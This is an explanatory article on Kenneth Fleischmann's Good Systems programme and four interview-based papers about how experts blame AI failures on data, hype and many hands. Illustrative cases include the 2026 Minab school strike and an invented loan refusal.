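# Kenneth Fleischmann on accountable and trustworthy AI and how people explain AI failures

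## Fleischmann, Good Systems and the study of 26 interviews

Kenneth R. Fleischmann is an information scientist at the University of Texas at Austin (UT Austin) who studies the role of human values in the design and use of technology. He was the founding chair of Good Systems, the university's research programme on ethical artificial intelligence. Around the time the programme began, he and his colleagues interviewed 26 people who build AI systems, make policy about them or deal with them as lawyers. The interviews led to four papers, which cover what experts blame when an AI system goes wrong, who is accountable for the harm, who was supposed to consider ethics beforehand, and whether a new system is good just because it is new.

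Stephen Slota is the first author of all four papers, and the findings are the whole team's work. Fleischmann gives his personal views elsewhere, mainly in a 2019 essay and a 2026 interview.

### Human values and the design of technology

Fleischmann took his first degree in computer science and anthropology. He earned his doctorate in 2004 in science and technology studies, which examines how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. According to his UT Austin staff profile, *Ken Fleischmann*, he now chairs the university's Department of Information and is the founding editor of a journal on responsible computing.

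His interest in AI grew out of older work on computer models. The dblp bibliography page *Kenneth R. Fleischmann* begins in 2003 with *Bad numbers*, an article on coping with flawed decision support. In 2005 he and William Wallace argued for opening "the black box of models", and they later studied value conflicts among modellers and compared corporate, academic and government laboratories. Much of what his AI papers discuss was already in this work, namely that people act on the output of a program whose workings they cannot see, and that the program's makers have built their own priorities into it.

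One of Fleischmann's methods is value sensitive design. *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) describes it as a way of designing technology that accounts for human values in a principled, structured and comprehensive way throughout the design process. Designers find out what the people affected care about and treat those concerns as requirements, alongside speed or cost. In *Good systems, bad data?*, Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that the method is good at revealing hidden values but gives less help with building a system that honours them. Turning a value such as fairness into a specification depends on the context and still takes judgement.

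Fleischmann gave a small example of this way of working in Good Systems' interview *We Chose the Right Problem* (2026). His group was developing AI-equipped hand tools for skilled trades and first planned to put the AI inside the tool. Then the researchers talked to users and learned how important it was for workers to own and control their data. (In logistics, Fleischmann says, employers hand out smartphones that record how long a bathroom break lasts.) Because employers usually provide the tools, the group switched to an attachment, which a worker can own even when the company owns the tool.

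### What Fleischmann means by a good system

In *Designing AI Technologies that Benefit Society*, Fleischmann (2019) defines AI technologies as systems that interpret data correctly, learn from it and use what they learn to identify the best solution to a problem. He objects to the word "best" because engineers normally use it to mean accurate, precise or efficient, and a solution can be all of these and still be bad for people. He compares such a solution to an operation that counts as a success even if the patient dies. He defines a good system as a partnership between humans and AI that addresses society's needs and values.

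This leaves the questions of whose values should count and what to do when values conflict. Fleischmann defines values as the "guiding principles of what people consider important in life", and he expects them to conflict. Most people want both privacy and security but differ in how much of one they would give up for the other. Inside a company, innovation conflicts with reliability, and meeting a firm deadline conflicts with finishing the work properly. Honesty conflicts with obedience, because a boss who asks for an employee's real opinion may not want to hear it. An engineer who has noticed a fault in a system may face all of these conflicts at once.

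The essay has no rule for settling such conflicts. Fleischmann points out that philosophers still disagree about whether intentions or consequences make a person good, and he left the definition of a good system as work for the programme's first four years. He is more definite about where the danger comes from. In his account, developers mostly mean no harm, but they follow learned routines, see everyone around them doing the same, and so never stop to consider what they are making. He calls this "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking, a term from the political theorist Langdon Winner. This is also why, as a teacher, he wants students to notice that a design decision is an ethical decision. He does not expect a college course to improve anybody's character, and he doubts that any design decision is purely technical.

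### The programme

UT Austin began planning its "grand challenges" in 2016, when it invited researchers to propose large problems that no single department could handle. This led to three challenges: one on the resilience of Texas, one on health, and Good Systems. The university launched Good Systems, the last of the three, on 20 September 2019 (UT Austin, *Good Systems Grand Challenge Launched*). Each challenge was to receive $10 million of internal money over eight to ten years, according to slides by UT Austin (2021).

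At the launch, Fleischmann's plan was to spend 2019 to 2023 defining and developing Good Systems and 2023 to 2027 applying the results in the technology sector and in governance, according to The Daily Texan's *Good Systems team hosts fireside chat to celebrate launch* (2019). He chaired the programme in its first year, handed over to Junfeng Jiao of the School of Architecture, and was chair again in 2025–26. Chandra Bhat, a transportation engineer and founding member, took over in September 2026 for 2026–27, the final year. By 2025 the programme had 147 active researchers, six core projects and $21 million in outside funding, according to Good Systems (2025).

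The definition of "good" has become more specific over time. In his essay, Fleischmann listed freedom, honesty, creativity, equality and wealth as examples of human values, but did not say which values a system must serve to count as good. The programme's first annual report, Good Systems (2020), called for AI that follows broadly accepted values such as transparency, agency, trust, equality and justice. In the 2025 version, a good system enhances people's agency, fosters trust and transparency, and supports an open and participatory society. This version no longer mentions equality or justice, although one of the six core projects was still about racial equity.

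In the handover letters in *Changing of the Chairs*, Fleischmann and Bhat (2026) are both convinced that the founding question was the right one. Fleischmann writes that the core teams all reached the same conclusion, that society shapes the effects of AI systems as much as technology does. He also admitted to Good Systems that he had wrongly expected blue-collar jobs to be the most exposed to automation, and had not foreseen how much generative AI, which produces text and images, would threaten knowledge workers like himself.

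### How the team ran the interviews

The study behind the four papers used semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can also ask follow-ups. The team looked for people professionally involved in AI and e-mailed them. Eight of the 26 participants were technology stakeholders, who design AI systems. Ten were policy stakeholders, who are involved in regulating them, and eight were legal stakeholders, who interpret the law as it applies to AI. Slota and colleagues use "stakeholder" to mean anyone who influences AI or is affected by it.

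The technologists came first. The interviewers asked them about trade-offs between values, about their relations with other stakeholders and about the wider ethical implications of their own work. For this the team took inspiration from the Envisioning Cards, a set of prompts from value sensitive design that get technical people thinking about the downstream effects of what they make. Partly on the basis of the answers, the team then chose six emerging applications of AI to put to the lawyers and policymakers:

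- autonomous vehicles
- priority lists for organ transplants
- AI agents in call centres
- decisions on bank loans
- medical diagnosis and treatment
- advice to courts on criminal sentences

This order was practical because a lawyer may not know which AI capabilities are real and which are fictional, and a concrete case of known scope keeps the conversation on the real ones. The drawback is that the lawyers and policymakers were responding to an agenda that came partly from the technologists.

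The team worked through the transcripts by thematic analysis, which means that researchers label passages with short codes and then group the codes into themes that the material itself suggests. Several broad themes emerged, and the team wrote them up separately. All four papers have the same seven authors, as dblp shows:

- *Good systems, bad data?* (2020) is about the tendency to blame AI failures on the data, and about hype.
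- *Something New Versus Tried and True* (2021) is about whether "innovative" AI is also "good" AI.
- *Many hands make many fingers to point* (2021) is about why it is hard to hold anyone accountable when many people have had a part in building a system. It appeared online in November 2021 and in a journal issue of 2023.
- *Locating the work of artificial intelligence ethics* (2023) is about who does the work of AI ethics, and how personal values and professional commitments shape it. A panel of the Association for Information Science and Technology unanimously picked it as the best AI paper of 2022, according to ASIS&T's *AI SIG Best Paper of 2022*.

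Since all four rest on one set of conversations, agreement between them does not count as independent confirmation.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

People use "accountability", "responsibility" and "liability" almost interchangeably in everyday speech, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI failures. Accountability means being obliged to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The team cites a 2007 article on accountability by the political scientist Mark Bovens, whose definition is close to this one. Responsibility means having a duty to see that something goes well, or deserving blame when it does not. Liability means that a person or company is legally required to pay for a harm or repair it.

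Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that reads scans, the system misses a tumour, and a doctor relies on the result. The doctor was responsible for the patient's care, and deserves blame if she ignored plain signs of an error. The hospital's managers are accountable if a review board can make them explain how they tested the system before buying it, and can order them to stop using it. The hospital is liable if it has to pay the patient damages.

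One of these can easily be present without the others. A court might order the hospital to pay even though nobody there did anything blameworthy. The engineer who trained the system on too few scans might deserve much of the blame but never have to explain himself to anyone.

People can also be responsible for what has already happened or for what still needs doing. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* makes this distinction for groups. In the first case, something has gone wrong and nobody can tell who was responsible. In the second, something needs doing that takes many people acting together, and the difficulty is dividing up the duty. An organisation can be very good at finding out who was to blame for a failure and still have nobody whose job is to prevent the next one.

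### What 26 interviews can show

A study like this is good at showing what kinds of explanation experts give and the reasoning behind them, but it cannot measure how common each explanation is. When the team writes that "many" participants thought something, they mean many of the 26 people interviewed. Slota and colleagues suggest surveys through professional societies to find out whether the findings hold more widely.

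The participants also largely selected themselves. The interviews took time and were unpaid, so those who agreed were probably already interested in AI ethics. If people who care about ethics tend to overlook designers' part in a failure, one would not expect less interested colleagues to do better, though the study has no evidence on them. Eighteen of the 26 agreed to be named, and at least two had ties to Fleischmann: Peter Stone, a UT Austin computer scientist and fellow founding member of Good Systems, and Hal Daumé III, who co-wrote a 2016 paper with Fleischmann.

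The team's definition of a stakeholder includes people whom AI affects, but it interviewed nobody simply as an affected person. Its three groups of interviewees design AI systems, regulate them or interpret the law. Someone who was refused a loan or convicted of a crime might explain an AI failure quite differently.

The interviews also predate ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022. Judging by the ethics approval number, 2018-10-0015, the university's review board probably opened the file in October 2018, and the first paper came out two years later. Apart from the call-centre agents, the six applications are systems that drive, rank, diagnose or predict, and the participants were not thinking of chatbots that write essays or agents that do a day's work on their own. Fleischmann would probably not think this invalidates the study. He complained to Good Systems that people now often equate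 AI with generative AI and overlook less visible kinds, such as the software that directs gig workers between deliveries.

Cisco Systems, the maker of network equipment, paid for the research with a grant on the legal implications of connected devices, machine learning and AI, and one of the seven authors, Chris Shenefiel, worked for Cisco. *Many hands make many fingers to point* declares no conflict of interest. It reports that the other six authors prepared the material and collected and analysed the data, while all seven contributed to the conception and design and commented on drafts. A technology company has a stake in where the law puts the blame for AI failures. It is hard to see Cisco's influence in the results, though, since the first paper criticises technologists for letting their own part in a failure go unnoticed.

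Cisco funded the papers, which are best described as work from the Good Systems period, by some of the same people and with the same concerns, rather than as a product of the programme. The team's acknowledgements thank Cisco for the funding and do not mention Good Systems. The programme's first annual report does not include the study or the grant in its lists of projects, publications and awards. Fleischmann was the chair of Good Systems, and his co-author Sherri Greenberg became one of its research directors.

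The most important limit on the findings is that the team did not examine any code or watch anyone at work, and took what people said about their work largely at face value. When a participant says that biased data caused a bad result, the interview is evidence of how that person explains the failure. Finding out whether the data was the cause would require examining the system.

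## Why AI failures are blamed on the data

When an AI system treats people unfairly or makes a harmful mistake, experts often say the data was bad. Slota and colleagues kept hearing this in their interviews, and their 2020 paper is about what this explanation leaves out.

The explanation has an obvious basis in how machine learning works. To build a model that recognises tumours or risky loans, programmers give an algorithm a large set of examples, called training data, instead of writing out rules. The algorithm finds patterns in the examples, and the resulting model applies them to new cases. If the training data contain few examples of some kind of case, the model will usually handle that kind badly.

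Slota and colleagues think that blaming the data, though reasonable, has become a habit. People admire the algorithm when an AI system does well, but trace the harm to incomplete or biased data when it does harm. Designers regard the data as beyond their control, so their own choices in building and deploying the system get little attention.

### Credit for the algorithm, blame for the data

The paper begins with popular stories about AI. In the success stories, software reads X-rays better than trained doctors, or IBM's Watson competes on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the credit goes to a learning algorithm whose workings hardly anyone can see. In the stories about racist sentencing or discriminatory hiring software, the data gets the blame.

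The interviews support the claim that people blame data for failures much better than the claim that they credit algorithms for successes. None of the participants quoted in the paper credits an algorithm with a success. The technologists saw data as a key factor in both how well a system works and how it fails. One of them needed "lots and lots of data" for deep learning and complained that the company's business units kept theirs in separate databases. Giving algorithms all the credit may be more typical of press coverage than of the people who build AI.

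Several participants blamed the data. "The data is what you got," one technologist said, adding that biased data gives a biased result and unbiased data does not. An AI expert called the training data a model's "entire universe of knowledge". A legal participant described models that work poorly for people of some racial heritages because the data included too few of them. A commercial researcher similarly said that systems already in use work much better for men, people with lighter skin and the well-off.

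These participants were describing a real problem, but the technologist's claim that unbiased data will not give a biased result is weak. If this claim were true, nothing else about a system could make it unfair, and there would be no reason to examine its design.

### Choices that designers overlook

The same technologist thought the problem went beyond the person writing the algorithm, "back to the very data collection itself". Others felt stuck for practical reasons. A researcher who worked on climate said that most of the available data sets were small and fragmented. Bias is also hard to see, and often nobody notices it until the analysis is finished or the system is in use.

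But Slota and colleagues report that participants felt the data was out of their control "other than in selection and collection", which is a large exception. Selecting data is a decision, and so is using data one knows is incomplete.

A leader at a company that sells computers came close to saying this. The company might take its data from its own website, where, the participant joked, only "technical geeks" shop. The data would then over-represent technical buyers, "not because we're evil people" but because they are the ones who buy computers there. The participant also wondered whether the company might find a bias and decide it was acceptable for its purpose, then added that maybe it mattered very much.

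Whether it matters depends on how the company decides to use the data. A model that learned from these customers might be quite good at recommending accessories to them, but the same model could badly mislead a company that wanted to know what schools or pensioners need.

Suppose two banks have identical and perfectly accurate records of past loans. One trains its model to predict which applicants will repay, and the other to predict which will be most profitable. The banks will refuse different people, and nobody could explain the difference by examining the records.

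Slota and colleagues add that commercial pressure makes such choices worse. Being first to market can take priority over finding data that covers everyone, and designers may dismiss a known bias as irrelevant or impossible to correct. Many of the standards proposed for ethical AI focus on the design of the algorithm, but the people doing that work believe the important things have already happened by then.

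The team inferred from how people talked, not from examining their systems, that design choices escape scrutiny. No participant admitted to blaming the data to avoid responsibility, but in the interviews experts explained unfair results without mentioning their own decisions.

### Hype as another loss of control

The researchers in the study also felt they had no control over how the media presented their results. One had written a paper for the security community, collecting stories of algorithms that produced unexpected outcomes. Press reports took precise statements from it out of context. The researcher had assumed that people "would always read the full paper" and was not prepared for readers who "cherry pick certain lines". A technologist working on autonomous vehicles also complained of a "lack of control" when the media cover research, and did not know what anyone could do about it.

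Slota and colleagues use "hype" to mean the distortion of AI results once they leave the community that produced them. They see a parallel with how participants talked about data. The designers believed that bad data took away their control over the results, and that bad reporting took away their control over how the public saw those results.

The parallel describes how the researchers talked well, but it explains less about where hype comes from. Companies and researchers also exaggerate what their own systems can do, so a researcher who blames only journalists overlooks the profession's own part, much like a designer who blames only the data.

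Participants worried about hype that makes AI look better than it is and hype that makes it frightening. One technologist had read many grandiose claims about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), expected many such projects to fail, and feared that people would then "grow cold" on the more modest things machine learning can do. That disillusionment had not set in by January 2026, when US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy, as O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

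The frightening kind of hype comes largely from films. A legal participant said that Hollywood frames AI for most people, who think of *The Terminator* and then discuss ethics as if machines were sentient. The participant added that nobody would demand an ethics programme for Microsoft Word. Slota and colleagues warn that people who think only sentient machines raise ethical questions will not ask any about ordinary software, even though a program that helps a judge choose a sentence can do great harm without being sentient. The University of Michigan's science and technology policy programme (STPP, 2026) similarly complained in a January memo that AI sensationalism distracts from real harms.

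### Whether better data would be enough

Slota and colleagues conclude that better data will not necessarily make a system more ethical, because people can still misuse or misunderstand a system with perfect data. In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, made a stronger argument about the model itself rather than how people use it.

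One of Hooker's examples was compression. Engineers often shrink a large model so that it runs faster or fits on a phone, for instance by deleting many of its internal connections. In experiments, this hardly changed a model's overall accuracy but disproportionately raised its errors on groups that were rare in the training data. The data hadn't changed, so the additional errors came from the decision to compress. Some privacy techniques have a similar effect because they limit how much a model can learn from any one person's record, which reduces accuracy most for groups with few records.

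People who blame the data can fairly reply that these groups were rare in the data to begin with, and that compression might have done them no special harm if the data had been balanced. Hooker answered that nobody can balance a data set for every group that matters, because that would require knowing all the groups in advance and recording sensitive facts, such as race, about everyone in the data. Changing the model's design is sometimes more practical.

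There is also good evidence that data problems are common and neglected. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States for *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021). Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data caused later ones. One reason was that building models brought more prestige than checking data. UQ Business School's *Question the hype* names two main causes of failed AI projects. The first is a lack of good processes for getting the right data to the right place. The second is that nobody had established that the organisation needed the project, which better data would not fix.

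This research undermines the excuse that Slota and colleagues describe, but it need not contradict them. If data is bad because companies do not reward people for checking it, then it results from work that someone did badly or left undone, and is not simply "what you got". One can accept that most failures begin in the data and still hold that designers and their employers could do something about it.

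In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, management professor Michael Santoro (2026) distinguishes failures caused by imperfect information from those caused by imperfect systems. When the information is wrong, a human relying on it would make the same mistake. An imperfect system draws a bad conclusion from correct facts. Santoro's example is a military system that learns fighters misused one civilian vehicle and then classifies all similar vehicles as targets. Wrong information calls for better checking and updating, while an unreliable system calls for more testing and research.

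Santoro also points out that "data" can mean either the examples a model learned from or the information people feed into the finished system. The participants in the 2020 paper mostly meant the examples. A model that learned from excellent examples can still give a wrong answer if people feed it outdated information.

The distinction is useful, but real cases do not always fit it. One of Santoro's examples of imperfect information is Epic Systems' model for warning hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A 2021 study found that the model missed about two-thirds of the cases at one hospital. Santoro blames the patient records, which staff filled in late or in fields that the model "could not parse". But a product for hospitals has to work with records as hospitals keep them, so if it cannot read them, that is at least partly a failure of design or of testing before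 use.

Nobody knows whether more AI failures come from data or from models. Santoro notes that the field hardly measures how often AI does harm compared with how often it could have. Without such figures, claims that "most" failures come from either one are guesses.

### The strike on the school in Minab

A 2026 dispute shows how much an explanation based on data can leave out. Fleischmann and his co-authors did not apply the 2020 paper's argument to this case themselves.

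On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. Counts of the dead differ. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT. The school was next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and US databases still listed the site as military.

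US forces were planning strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite pictures, intercepted communications and other sources into one view of the battlefield and suggests courses of action. More than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours of the war. Less than two weeks in, the admiral in charge of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, praised "advanced AI tools" for helping leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. His praise fits the pattern of crediting the technology with success.

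Blame for the strike departed from the pattern at first. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that critics suspected AI almost immediately. People close to the military pointed to the data instead, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile lists of targets. By 11 March a preliminary investigation had linked the strike to outdated targeting data, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that an intelligence error was probably the cause. In June, Santoro used Minab as a clear case of imperfect information, arguing that a human consulting the same database would have reached the same conclusion.

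The record was wrong, and military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. Later reports also explain how the error survived for years and why nobody caught it before the strike. The fullest is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which Torpey (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*.

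Walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The teams that work to prevent civilian harm had lost about 90% of their staff across the Defense Department. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the site before the launch. The pace of the opening attack also left less time for checks.

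One set of sources said that some users expected Maven to point out old or contradictory records, but that no warning came. Officials could not say why users expected this. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a different account, from CNN, whose sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-check old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

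All these sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the details may change. If the reports are broadly right, "outdated data" is a true but incomplete explanation. Without the wrong record, the missiles would probably not have hit the school, but people also decided how to connect the databases, how many staff to keep, how fast to strike and how far to trust the software. Santoro wrote before the July and September reports, and the argument that a human would have made the same mistake holds only for someone who looked at nothing but the database, because the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

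Palantir's defence resembles what the technologists told Slota and colleagues. The company told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government has the main responsibility for data quality. After the strike, however, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This does not prove that the earlier software malfunctioned, but it suggests that the software could have checked for bad data if someone had decided to build that in. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

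Blaming the AI alone would be just as incomplete. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner without any AI, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. The press has nevertheless simplified the Minab findings by blaming the AI. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only the AI as a cause, while the article's summary also lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts. The researchers in the 2020 paper complained about this kind of distortion.

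Human rights investigators did not accept old data as an excuse, because they held that anyone who uses information to kill has a duty to check it first. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

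Some targeting experts hope that more AI will prevent a repeat, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a human reviewer. This check would probably have flagged the school in Minab, but it would not have helped if the reviewer had ignored the alert, as CNN's sources say officials ignored the warnings they already had.

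## How accountability is lost among many hands

Blaming the data is one way to shift responsibility, and people working on a project with many contributors have many others. *Many hands make many fingers to point* is about this wider problem.

The participants described a long chain of different people who design, develop, deploy and regulate an AI system. The team calls this distributed agency, meaning that many people, organisations and technical parts share control over what the system does. Existing arrangements for accountability, responsibility and liability fit this badly, which the team sees as an obstacle to designing accountable systems. Users who lack in-depth knowledge of how a system works are worst off, because they cannot challenge it when it affects their lives and can end up with an unfair share of the risk.

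When Slota presented *Many hands make many fingers to point* in April 2021, the summary suggested thinking about accountability less in terms of how people build AI and more in terms of how they understand, regulate and contest it. The published paper puts more emphasis on building, since it also calls for systems that people can question and adjust. Both versions focus more on what an affected person can do than on finding a culprit.

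### Thompson, Nissenbaum and Bovens

The "problem of many hands" is older than the debate about AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Thompson (1980) used the phrase for a problem of modern government, where so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. Thompson thought that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome, and did so knowingly and freely.

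Thompson (2014) argued in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that more people meet these tests than one might expect. Much depends on how the outcome is described. It may be impossible to name anyone who caused the environmental damage of a huge oil spill, but much easier to name those who skipped the usual precautions while drilling the well. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because some faults are so common in organisations that any competent manager should expect them and guard against them, even without knowing which employee will commit them.

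Still, the harm can be far greater than the sum of everyone's individual faults. Thompson proposed putting named people in charge of monitoring how an organisation works and correcting its weaknesses, so that it is clear whom to blame if a weakness left in place leads to the next failure. He admitted that, ironically, this involves even more people.

Thompson also criticised the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge individuals. The commission blamed a "failure of imagination" and wrote that "information was not shared", so reformers could not tell whose job they should change. An expert who blames an AI failure on biased data also leaves out whose job should change.

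The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996 and described three further barriers to accountability. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable, and therefore as nobody's fault. People blame the computer itself. And companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for what it does. People have since come to treat biased data much like bugs, as a defect so widely expected that it seems to excuse everyone.

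Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor has to answer to, such as a boss, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The consequences for the actor can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman who exposes mismanagement usually cannot punish anyone, but a parliament can act on the findings.

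This definition excludes some things that people often call accountability. Bovens argues that publishing information is not enough because it does not ensure that any particular forum will examine it. Consulting people in advance does not count either, since an actor gives account after the fact. Value sensitive design may well lead to better systems, but by this standard, asking people what they care about does not make the designers accountable to them. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson (2022) took a similar view of what accountability requires and concluded that it does not yet fully exist for algorithms.

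The 2021 paper does not cite Thompson or Nissenbaum, although its title recalls the problem they both discussed, Thompson in relation to officials and Nissenbaum in relation to computing. The interviews add to their accounts by including regulators in the chain, rather than treating them as outside overseers, and by drawing attention to the person who receives the system's result. In Bovens's terms, someone who cannot tell how a system reached its result cannot act as a forum, and may not know which forum to approach.

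### An illustration: a refused loan

The following case is invented, though bank loans were a topic in the interviews. A woman asks a bank for a loan to open a bakery. She has always paid her bills on time, but three years ago she stopped work for eight months to nurse her father. The bank's AI system treats a gap in earnings as a sign of risk, and her score falls just below the cut-off.

| Party | What it controlled | What it could know | To whom it answers |
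|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Which records it collected and sold | Whether the records were accurate, but not how a model would weigh them | Its customers, and people whose records contain errors |
| Model developer | What the model predicts and which facts it uses | How a gap in earnings affects scores in general, but nothing about this applicant | The vendor |
| Vendor | The finished product, including what bank staff can see and enter | Test results and complaints from banks | The banks that buy the product |
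| Bank | Whether to buy the system, where to set the cut-off, when staff may overrule a score | Its own refusals and bad debts, but little about the inside of the model | Its owners, the regulator and the courts |
| Loan officer | What to tell the applicant and whether to pass her case on | The applicant's story, her score and a brief reason for it | A manager |
| Regulator | Lending rules and which banks to inspect | Patterns across many loans, if it asks for the figures | The government and the courts |

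The applicant explains the gap to the loan officer, who believes her but has nowhere to enter the explanation. As the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023) points out, a computer can process only the kinds of input that it is equipped to receive, so it cannot take account of an unexpected fact as a human lender could. (The human lender is no ideal either. The same article notes that lenders can be prejudiced, and that a model trained on their past decisions often inherits the prejudice.)

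The officer sends the case to the bank's credit department, which replies that the score is correct and that the cut-off is the same for everyone. If the department asked the vendor, the vendor would say that the product works as specified in the contract and that the bank chose the cut-off. The developer would say that the model reflects how past borrowers behaved. The data supplier would say, truthfully, that the record contains no error. The regulator looks for unlawful patterns across thousands of loans and is unlikely to reopen a single refusal that seems to break no rule.

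Nobody in this chain has lied, and most of the answers are reasonable. But the applicant can complain only to the loan officer, who has almost no power over the result. The developer could change how the model treats gaps in earnings but owes her no explanation. Every party is accountable to somebody, yet none has to justify this decision to anyone able to judge it. The bank may give her a written reason, such as "insufficient earnings history", but she still has no forum that can decide whether it was a good reason.

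Thompson's advice to describe the outcome narrowly helps here. The question "Who refused the loan?" has no good answer, but somebody decided that any gap in earnings should count against an applicant, somebody set the cut-off, and somebody decided that loan officers may not overrule a score. The companies could probably identify those people quickly if someone required them to.

The loan officer takes the applicant's anger. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because it absorbs blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An article on AIhub adds that people in this position quietly correct the system's mistakes before they do harm, and that the AI gets credit for being reliable. For example, a loan officer who gets several good applicants approved each month by calling head office makes the model look better than it is.

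One of the legal participants in the 2020 paper thought that the few laws adopted so far put more of the burden on "AI users", meaning companies, such as the bank here, that buy AI and build it into their products. Slota and colleagues worry about placing accountability on users who have little control over problems such as biased or incomplete data. That worry is fair for the training data, but the bank chose the system, set the cut-off and could have refused to buy from a vendor that would not explain its product. It is also the only company in the chain that the applicant has dealt with. It seems reasonable to make the bank answer first, provided that it can get answers from the vendor. The main concern of the 2021 paper is users like the applicant, who is in a much weaker position than the bank.

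### What other studies found

Orr and Davis (2020) reported similar views in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, for which they interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia about where ethical responsibility lies. The practitioners attributed it to a range of other parties and accepted a limited share themselves. They were a little more self-critical than the people in the Texas interviews, who hardly mentioned designers' own choices when discussing data.

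In 2023 Widder and Nafus published interviews with 27 AI engineers from industry, academia and open-source projects. Under responsible AI guidelines, engineers are supposed to consider how their systems might do harm, but the interviewees often felt that this was not their job or that they had no power to do anything about it. Part of the reason may be that engineers build AI systems from existing software modules, which pass through many hands before they become a product. Someone who writes a general module for recognising faces may not know whether it will be used to sort holiday photos or identify protesters.

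According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *AI in your supply chain*, the academics Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argue that the many hands problem is much more complex in AI supply chains than it was in earlier computing, and that traditional ways of governing technology urgently need rethinking.

These studies give the Texas team independent support because the researchers spoke to different people. But Orr and Davis, like Widder and Nafus, relied on what practitioners told them. An engineer who says she couldn't fix a problem may be right, or she may never have tried to.

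*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on hospital AI, finds that people often confuse legal liability with the duties of clinicians, the hospital's duty of oversight and the obligations of vendors. All four remain poorly specified. In one study it covers, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs, but it was unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases. Another study tested a way of combining AI with clinicians' judgement to diagnose COVID-19, but did not settle how the developers, the hospital's data specialists and the treating doctor should share responsibility.

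### Whether the law already solves the problem

A lawyer might find all this overstated, because courts have long dealt with harms with several causes. Under joint liability, a victim can claim the full amount from any one of the parties at fault and leave them to divide the cost. Strict liability makes a party pay even if it was not careless, and product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from its defective products. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car does not need to find out which engineer made the mistake.

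Companies are also easier to find than individuals. Masley points out in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that OpenAI can face enormous condemnation whenever another ChatGPT user loses touch with reality, while people who feed each other's delusions online stay anonymous and rarely face consequences. The public can pressure a corporation, and the corporation can reprogram its software.

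This objection is convincing where the harm is serious and obvious, but much less so for the bakery loan. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software but, according to slides by HPI (2026), a German computing institute, it misses harm that arises without a defect. The bank's system did what its makers intended. The directive is also meant for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so a refusal of credit would not qualify. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in opaque systems, but the EU withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

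The applicant might have a case under discrimination law, since women more often take time off to care for relatives. But to make that case, she would need figures about other applicants, which the bank holds. She would also first have to suspect that something was wrong, and someone who receives a polite refusal with a plausible reason may never think of suing. The public outcry that Masley describes is unlikely to start over one small loan.

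Who is liable is also a different question from who is to blame. *(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* (2026) argues that the two questions call for different information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing only on liability overlooks other valuable parts of responsibility, such as having to answer for what one did. A bank that pays to settle a claim may never have to explain its model to anyone. If such claims cost enough, the bank will probably investigate for its own sake, but it can keep what it learns to itself.

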